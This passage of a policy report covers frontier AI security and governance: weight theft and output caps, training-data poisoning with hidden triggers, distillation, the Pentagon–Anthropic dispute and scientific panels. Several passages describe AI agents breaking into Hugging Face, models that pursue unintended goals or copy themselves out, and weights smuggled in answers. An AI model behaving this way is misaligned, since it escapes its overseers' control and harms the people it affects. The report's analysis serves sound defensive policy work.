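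The thief can shorten the ten-day copying time by compressing the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression designed for theft can cut the time significantly, since a thief may accept a slightly worse copy. If the thief compressed Heron to a fifth of its size, copying would take two days and the chance of detection would fall to 51%.

The example also leaves out the answers sent to Heron's customers, which use the same route. If each customer received 2,000 words a day, or about 12 kilobytes, roughly eight million customers would use up the whole allowance. A developer with more customers could run copies of the model in ten data centres, each with its own cap, but a thief who got into all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a day. The thief might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying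 LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking answers for hidden pieces, with the aim of making a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from walking out with a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. A company can also notice a leak and fail to stop it. OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet in May, but the company did not act in time.

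RAND's experts disagreed sharply about capping how much data a system can send out. Some thought caps would be extremely useful with almost no downside, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems, because a cap causes little disruption on a research cluster that sends out little data, but much more on a popular public service.

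### Suppliers and tampering with training

An attacker who cannot breach Heron's developer may be able to breach one of its suppliers. RAND's SL3 covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered attacks through software suppliers feasible even for weak attackers, because AI developers rely heavily on free code that anyone can contribute to. Hardware is harder to tamper with, but the tampering is also harder to detect. SL5 allows only suppliers that are part of the company or extremely reliable, which is demanding for developers that depend on a handful of chip manufacturers.

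Sabotage of training gets less attention than theft. RAND left the poisoning of training data out of its list of 38 attack methods because it was studying the theft of model weights. Yet poisoning may need very little access, since an attacker could post documents on the public web without breaking into a developer's systems. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever their input contained a particular phrase. More harmful hidden behaviour might be harder to plant.

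To detect tampering, developers can take a digital fingerprint of every approved data file and program, then check that it still matches when training starts. A separate team can rerun part of the training and compare the results. Testers can also search the finished model for hidden triggers. Fingerprints reveal changes made after approval but not a file that was bad from the start, and testers cannot try every phrase that might be a trigger.

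A newer standard for SL5 puts more emphasis on sabotage. Its *Threat Model* chapter covers poisoned data and hidden backdoors, and it treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider.

### What ordinary security standards cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for information security. To be certified, an organisation lists its risks, chooses measures to deal with them and has an outside auditor check that it follows its own process. OpenAI and Anthropic are both certified. Certification is good evidence that a company manages security systematically, but it does not indicate whether the company could stop ten professional hackers or a foreign state.

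American guidance is more specific. NIST publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security measures for federal computer systems, and a shorter set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information. RAND's SL3 includes the contractor rules or an equivalent, and SL4 includes the strictest of the usual federal standards for cloud services.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts the NIST catalogue for frontier developers. It includes 43 measures that developers would have to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings. Its goal is protection against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. The group behind it, the SL5 Task Force, includes more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres and national security.

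The government's own guidance is less advanced, and developers have no official AI standard to meet yet. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data centres. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is closer to what AI security requires. A developer that signs the Code must decide which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches SL3, and any other attackers the developer expects. The chapter also suggests measures designed for AI, such as limits on output, background checks and inspection of training data for tampering. A reference framework by METR (2025), based partly on the Code, quotes the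 Code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" approach that goes beyond best practice. But each developer decides whether it expects an attack by a leading intelligence service, so a developer that wants to avoid the cost of SL4 has an incentive to judge such an attack unlikely.

General security standards fit AI poorly because they mostly protect records that a few people occasionally look up. Heron's weights are in constant use on thousands of chips, and researchers want to change them every day. AI data centres are also unusually valuable targets. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that this concentration of value attracts capable states and sophisticated insiders.

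### What only a state can supply

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top level of its security scale, impossible to reach at the time and expected that developers would need help from the national security agencies to get there. These agencies know which foreign groups are trying to break in and what tools they use. Much of that information is secret, so some of the developers' staff would need security clearances to receive it.

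Governments can also test a developer's security by staging a mock attack. Private firms offer this service, but few can imitate an intelligence agency that combines hacking with bribery, wiretaps and software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Governments can provide guarded sites built to block electronic eavesdropping, and only they have the power to arrest spies.

Some of this has become more practical since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build SL5 sites today with proven technology, including links that let data travel in only one direction. These sites would run finished models for purposes such as national security and emergency response. They would not solve the harder problem of training new models or serving the public with the same level of security.

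Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers were capable of much stronger security and should be required to provide it (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). ARI (2026) proposes that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring closer coordination and more information sharing. This would help but would not be enough, because American intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that several foreign services could already penetrate critical infrastructure.

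High security seriously reduces openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security levels to require closed facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Outside scientists would learn less about how the models work, and auditors would find it harder to get access because each additional person with access adds a security risk.

Requiring security clearances would also make hiring harder, because the United States normally gives them only to citizens and many researchers at its AI companies come from other countries. A developer that excluded these researchers would lose some of its best people, perhaps to a competitor abroad. It could instead require clearances only for the few people who can copy weights, but researchers without clearances would still know valuable ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods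 halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A spy can learn such a method in one conversation, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent.

How much security slows a developer down depends on the level. At SL3, a company can mostly work as usual. At SL5, staff might have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical drives, which the standard's chapter *Open Questions* says might rule out training one model at several sites. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND work, nevertheless proposes a national sprint in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Starting on the slow parts now seems sensible, because a secure building can't be put up in a month and a developer can decide later whether to use it. Requiring SL5 for every frontier model would be premature while nobody has shown that it works.

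### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers use the same technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that companies in China were extracting capabilities from American AI models on a large scale (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies said six firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

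Limits on outgoing data barely affect distillation. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about six gigabytes of text, which Heron could send in less than an hour and a half at the average rate its daily allowance permits. The developer has to look for suspicious activity instead, such as hundreds of new accounts asking similar questions around the clock. It can also check identities, limit the number of questions and hide the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training an imitator. These measures have gaps. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported on a flaw that let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could have made imitation cheaper. Strict limits also annoy honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to ask very large numbers of questions.

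Distillation is less dangerous than theft in one respect, because the copy is usually weaker than the original, particularly on subjects the imitator's questions did not cover. But the imitator decides which safeguards to add, if any. A government that wants to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands therefore has to think about who can buy access to a model as well as who can steal it.

### Weights that anyone can download

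Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose, which makes guarding those models afterward pointless. Outside scientists can then study the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company. But the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has pointed out that the developer gives up most of its ability to see how people use the model.

Published models also limit the value of guarding secret ones. If a free model could do everything Heron can, few people would bother to steal Heron. The EU Code therefore exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. China has embraced open release, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think this is narrowing China's gap with the United States.

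For most models, then, good security gives defenders more time, perhaps a few months for hacking, judging by UK AISI's estimates of closed models' lead over open ones. That extra time helps less against biological weapons, because defences such as new vaccines may take years to develop. A government worried about biological weapons would also have to influence which models developers release.

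## What can a government achieve as a customer, and when does cooperation become coercion?

A government can also influence developers by buying from them. It can put conditions in its contracts without a new law, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can, in principle, decline the contract. In 2026 Anthropic refused a condition set by the Pentagon, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

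### Conditions in a contract

Suppose an agency wants to use Heron to process benefit claims. The contract could require Heron's developer to submit each new version to government testers, protect the weights to RAND's SL3 and report incidents within 72 hours. If the developer broke these terms, the agency could stop paying, which is simpler than suing for a fine.

The closest precedent is FedRAMP, a US programme for approving cloud services. Since 2011, outside assessors have tested these services against NIST's catalogue of security measures, and once one agency approves a service, others can reuse the approval. Congress's auditors counted 390 approvals across 24 agencies in June 2017 and 926 two years later, so much more government computing ran on services that an assessor had checked. But 15 of the 24 agencies also admitted using services that had not gone through the programme, and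 a purchasing condition puts little pressure on suppliers if officials buy from those that ignore it.

Suppliers sometimes adopt a government's standard for their other customers too. Economists who studied California cities found that when a city required green certification for its own buildings, private developers there adopted the standard more often, partly because local builders had learned how to meet it. Cloud companies, by contrast, often sell a separate government version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the public Claude. A condition on how a model answers would probably affect only the government's version, but one on how the developer guards its weights or contains models during testing would be much harder to confine to a single customer.

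Federal buying rules make little use of this power for safety. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 directs agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Another, from December 2025, requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and suppliers to provide basic documentation. Neither sets a general requirement that suppliers test for dangerous abilities or meet a minimum standard for securing model weights. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, which limits the restrictions a developer can place on the government.

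California has moved to set up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The scheme covers only those suppliers, but the law firm Ropes & Gray cites it as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can shape what the wider market expects.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of everyone else's and demand information from industry, powers that no ordinary customer has. In October 2023, President Biden used the power to demand information. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests.

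For about 15 months, the United States legally required developers to share test results, without a new vote in Congress. Critics objected that a law about wartime production was a poor basis for supervising commercial software. The requirement was also easy to remove. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed its proposed rule for quarterly reports.

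In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Such an order would have been harder to defend than a demand for information. The rules for priority orders generally let a supplier refuse a customer that won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were part of those terms. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on the question.

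### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

Anthropic and the U.S. government had worked together for almost two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

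In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about citizens. The restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

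The Pentagon argued that the armed forces answer to the president and the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Officials were also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the company had raised concerns about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

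On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the Act applies to products the country needs, while the designation applies to products the government considers dangerous.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

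### Two designations and two courts

In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls it the first such designation of an American company. Different courts review designations under the two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
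|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law prompted by concern in 2010 about global technology suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also manipulating a product so as to deny its use |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
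| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version first. The government offered nothing to contradict this and instead argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

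Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

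Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

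Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it was listed alongside words such as "sabotage", and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas's view that it acted because of a dispute over contract terms is reasonable, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years and kept its contracts until it refused the Pentagon's terms. Lin's account explains more of what followed, though. A dispute over terms would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not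 why the president barred agencies with no military role from using it, or why Michael's memorandum listed the company's "hostile" dealings with the press among the risks.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

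At the start of December, therefore, one designation against Anthropic had been overturned and the other was still in force. The remaining designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and, as MeriTalk explains, stops contractors from using it on defence contracts. It does not forbid contractors to use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can still buy Claude.

Some contractors may drop Claude anyway. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome listed removing Anthropic's products entirely as one option for contractors, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses one other AI system for everything can avoid proving which work involved Claude. A punishment, like a safety condition, can therefore affect more than the government's own purchases.

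### Whether a supplier that can change its model is a security risk

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable in general. A developer could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances that testers would probably miss, and an army that relied on the model could discover this during a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. In Thayer's view, a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

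Any developer, including OpenAI and Google, could hide a flaw in a new version of its model as easily as Anthropic could, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model of this kind. The government's case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust. But an openly stated restriction is weak evidence of a plan for secret sabotage, because a company that meant to deceive the Pentagon would have done better to accept the terms.

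A buyer can reduce the risk without blacklisting anyone. It can test each version, keep the old one until the new one passes, and buy from several developers so that no single failure disables it. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could also decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Contractors that the Pentagon depends on might still build Claude into their own products, but the Pentagon could ban Claude in their contracts. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

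### Whether a contractor can refuse a voluntary test

The Pentagon dispute was about terms of use, not testing, but a developer asked to take part in a voluntary test now has to consider what the government could do if the developer refused. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* warns that Executive Order 14409's voluntary review may be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts.

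Anthropic may have had more to lose from customers that also sell to the government than from its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of its 2025 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Suppose a government test would cost Heron's developer $20 million in delay. If the worst it risked by refusing was losing a $100 million contract, it would gain by refusing unless it thought the chance of that loss was above 20%. If the government might instead blacklist it, at a cost of $3 billion, a chance above one in 150 would be enough to make it agree. One well-known case of blacklisting could keep the developer's estimate above that level without the government threatening anyone.

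Some developers still say no. Microsoft and Amazon, both large federal suppliers, did not sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, and there is no public evidence that the government punished them. Declining to join a public pledge is probably safer than refusing the NSA access to a model with strong hacking abilities, and a company with many other products is harder to hurt.

Getting more developers to take tests is less useful if they do so out of fear, which discourages candour in testing as it does in incident reporting. A frightened company can comply with the wording of a request but leave out its most worrying findings. It may also drop restrictions that it considers important for safety, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do.

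### Whether the state can punish a developer it needs

The government kept working with Anthropic while fighting it in court. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude. In April, after Lin had temporarily blocked the measures, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and press reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 for foreigners. In September Amodei signed the Accord beside Trump, four days after the appeals court ruled against his company.

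A government's dependence on a developer evidently makes punishing that developer harder, but not impossible. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems because, as Hegseth told Anthropic, it had many other suppliers. This would have been harder if only Claude could do the work. The NSA's interest in Mythos suggests that a developer gains some protection when its model can do something its rivals' models cannot. Buying from several developers protects the state against a supplier's veto, but also makes each developer easier to punish.

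### Capture and coercion

Capture happens when companies steer the decisions of the government that is supposed to regulate them. Coercion here means using public power to make a company do what the law does not require. Both are risks when a government depends on a few developers, because officials need the companies' knowledge and the companies need officials' goodwill.

The evidence for regulatory capture comes mostly from how the rules changed. SB 53 lost safety provisions after lobbying, New York cut its fines by 90%, and the government's early access to models shrank from 90 days in a draft order to 30. This doesn't prove capture, because lobbying sometimes succeeds when the companies are right, and legislators may have had good reasons to doubt that they could write stricter rules well. But the changes all favoured the companies, whose lobbyists understand the technology better than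 most legislators do.

The evidence for coercion is more direct and comes from decisions about individual companies. A federal judge found, based on the government's own documents, that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, which held the model back for about two weeks, is more ambiguous. The government may have had a sound security reason, but officials did not publish one, so outsiders cannot tell.

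Weak general rules can make coercion easier. If a law sets out what a developer must do, the company can show that it has complied, and officials need a reason to demand more. Where there is little law, officials have to rely on requests, and a company cannot know in advance which ones it can safely refuse. A developer that lobbies against every binding rule may therefore end up regulated through informal requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

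### Separating the buyer from the tester

An official who wants a contract signed should not also decide whether the supplier is dangerous. An official in a hurry to buy may overlook a bad test result, and one who is losing a negotiation may allege a new risk to gain leverage. Michael assessed Anthropic as a threat while negotiating with it. He is also building the Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system, so developers may have to report their worst failures through a system designed by someone who negotiates their contracts.

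The NSA has a similar conflict of interest, because it runs the classified tests but also uses such models and is part of the Pentagon. The independent assessors that Mingyan Liu wants would reduce this conflict. Moving all testing to CAISSI would help only if that centre were protected from political pressure.

Separating testing from purchasing has a drawback. A tester outside the purchasing office knows less than the buyer about how a model will be used, and can't threaten to cancel the contract if it fails, as the buyer can. The tester could instead publish a pass or fail result against fixed criteria, which every agency would then have to follow for every supplier.

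Written rules are not enough either. The Pentagon's regulations required someone other than the negotiator to assess the risk, and officials ignored them. Lin could enforce that rule in the section 3252 case, but only after the damage to Anthropic's business had begun. Congress could require the government to show a domestic company the evidence and hear its reply before any designation takes effect, with an exception for real emergencies. It could also adopt Henderson's reading of section 4713, under which the section would still cover a supplier that secretly sabotaged its product but not one that openly refused to sell on the government's terms.

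## What part do scientists play, and does their involvement change policy?

A government that cannot judge a model's risks itself can turn to scientists, although many of those who know the most work for developers. Some scientists review evidence for governments, and others join government testing bodies. A few meet colleagues from rival states to discuss shared dangers. Scientists have also tried to restrain their own field and publicly criticised companies.

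### The evidence dilemma

AI models improve faster than researchers can study their effects. A careful study of whether Heron helps beginners make a pathogen might take a year, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it. This delay creates the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, the choice between acting too early and acting too late.

How strong the evidence for a rule needs to be depends partly on how easily a government can drop the rule if it turns out to be bad. Suppose a study will show in a year whether Heron poses a certain danger. If it does, having no rule that year would cause $20 billion of harm. The rule would prevent that harm but cost $1 billion a year in delays and lost uses. Acting now therefore saves a net $19 billion if the danger is real, but wastes money if it isn't.

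If the rule expires after a year, it can waste at most $1 billion, and early action is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. If a useless rule would stay in force for ten years, it would waste $10 billion, and the chance would have to exceed about 34%. An expiry date lets a government act on much weaker evidence. The example makes waiting look better than it is, because few studies of AI settle a question within a year.

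Scientists can help by estimating that chance. Their advice is most useful when it moves the estimate across the government's threshold for action, and it has little use if the government would do the same thing without it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give them a shared account of the evidence. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and nonprofits. UK AISI and Bengio's institute in Montreal provide the secretariat.

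Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers for the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept and make no policy recommendations.

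Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report line by line. This takes days of negotiation and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Bengio's team doesn't need this approval, so it can write more freely, but governments can ignore it more easily. The second edition lists China among its nominating countries but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

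The 2026 edition found that models had improved quickly but unevenly. They solved mathematics olympiad problems at gold-medal level, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. The edition reported no effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing. It also concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and that several imperfect safeguards work better together than one alone.

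The writers judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control in a way that left people with no clear means of regaining it. Five months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People stopped the agents, so this does not strictly contradict the judgement, but a minister who had read only that judgement would have been badly prepared for the attack.

### The UN panel

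In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. No country has more than two members, so the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, have two each, the same as Germany.

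The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The findings cover much more than Bengio's other report, including education, human rights and child safety. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. For their governments, the panel may be the only adviser that is neither a developer nor a foreign state. The United States has its own testers, and it voted against appointing the panel's members.

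The panel has a strictly scientific mandate and may not prescribe policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a political conclusion for it at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, and that later policies may repeat this omission. Salvaggio acknowledges that page 38 of the same document blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. But lawmakers often copy definitions and seldom copy passages like that one, so the panel should correct the definition before the next edition.

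### Whether panels are too slow

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold between one annual edition and the next.

Panels can publish shorter documents between full reports. Bengio's team issued two updates in autumn 2025. The UN panel released a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is fast for 40 people on several continents, when the IPCC takes five years or more over each full assessment. It is still too slow for an emergency, when officials need advice within hours and have to rely on their own staff.

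In its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel on AI reported that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN for a watchdog that could check compliance with AI rules. Neither the United States nor China joined them. The timing does not show that the brief influenced the request, which diplomats had probably been preparing for some time.

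### How panels handle disagreement

A panel can hide a disagreement by averaging it. Suppose five members of a ten-person panel put the chance of a danger at 1% and the other five at 40%. The average is about 20%, which none of them believes. In the earlier example, a government that saw only the average would adopt a one-year rule and reject a ten-year one. If it knew about the split, it would see that half the panel favoured both rules and half favoured neither, and it could fund research on whatever divides them.

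The UK government has published principles for the *International AI Safety Report* under which its writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The 2026 edition does this for employment, where some economists expect new jobs to replace lost ones and others expect wages and employment to fall significantly. It also gives four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

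The UN panel's mandate also covers disagreement, but its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that members need not endorse every point. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that this plays down the disputes the panel exists to make visible, and that climate scientists had to earn public trust through openness. The criticism is fair, but the September brief was better because it separated two explanations for the Hugging Face attack. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic security, and the more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

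### Advisers with a stake in the answer

On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and research with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, so the advisers will have to work quickly for their report to influence its conclusions.

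Most of the council's first members are not scientists. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 people, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher, the physicist John Martinis. The physics organisation AIP called this a "striking departure" from the councils of four earlier presidents. But the White House can appoint up to 11 more members and has promised to name some soon.

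Zuckerberg and Huang also signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, so they may help judge how accountable their own companies are. The president could hardly dismiss a serious warning from them as hostile to business, which is one advantage of their involvement. But if the council finds little to worry about, outsiders will have no good reason to believe that finding.

Money seems to affect scientific conclusions in other fields. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The direction of any bias is harder to predict in AI, because people from the industry have issued some of the strongest warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Critics say warnings can also benefit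 a company, because they make its product sound powerful and can justify rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

A panel that excluded everyone with industry ties would lose much of its knowledge of current models. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with such ties in each of the UN panel's working groups. The UN panel admitted some, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. The *International AI Safety Report* is stricter and uses developers' staff as reviewers but not as writers. This seems better, because reviewers can correct technical errors without deciding the report's conclusions.

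### When politicians listen

Politicians can easily ignore scientific advice. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared less than two weeks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

The best evidence that advice can change a law comes from California. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise on frontier AI. In June 2025 they recommended more disclosure by developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 contains all three, and Newsom signed it about three months later. It probably helped that the governor had requested the advice and that Senator Wiener had a bill ready to amend. The group also recommended measures that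 developers could mostly accept, so the case doesn't show that scientists can overcome determined industry opposition.

In the European Union, outside experts drafted much of the AI Act's Code of Practice. Bengio and other independent academics chaired the groups that wrote it.

Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that scientific panels on climate and biodiversity have prompted collective action when they balanced scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The IPCC's first report in 1990 helped bring about the UN climate treaty of 1992. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60% since then, which suggests that scientists find it easier to persuade governments to sign a treaty than to accept the cost of carrying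 it out.

### Scientists on the government payroll

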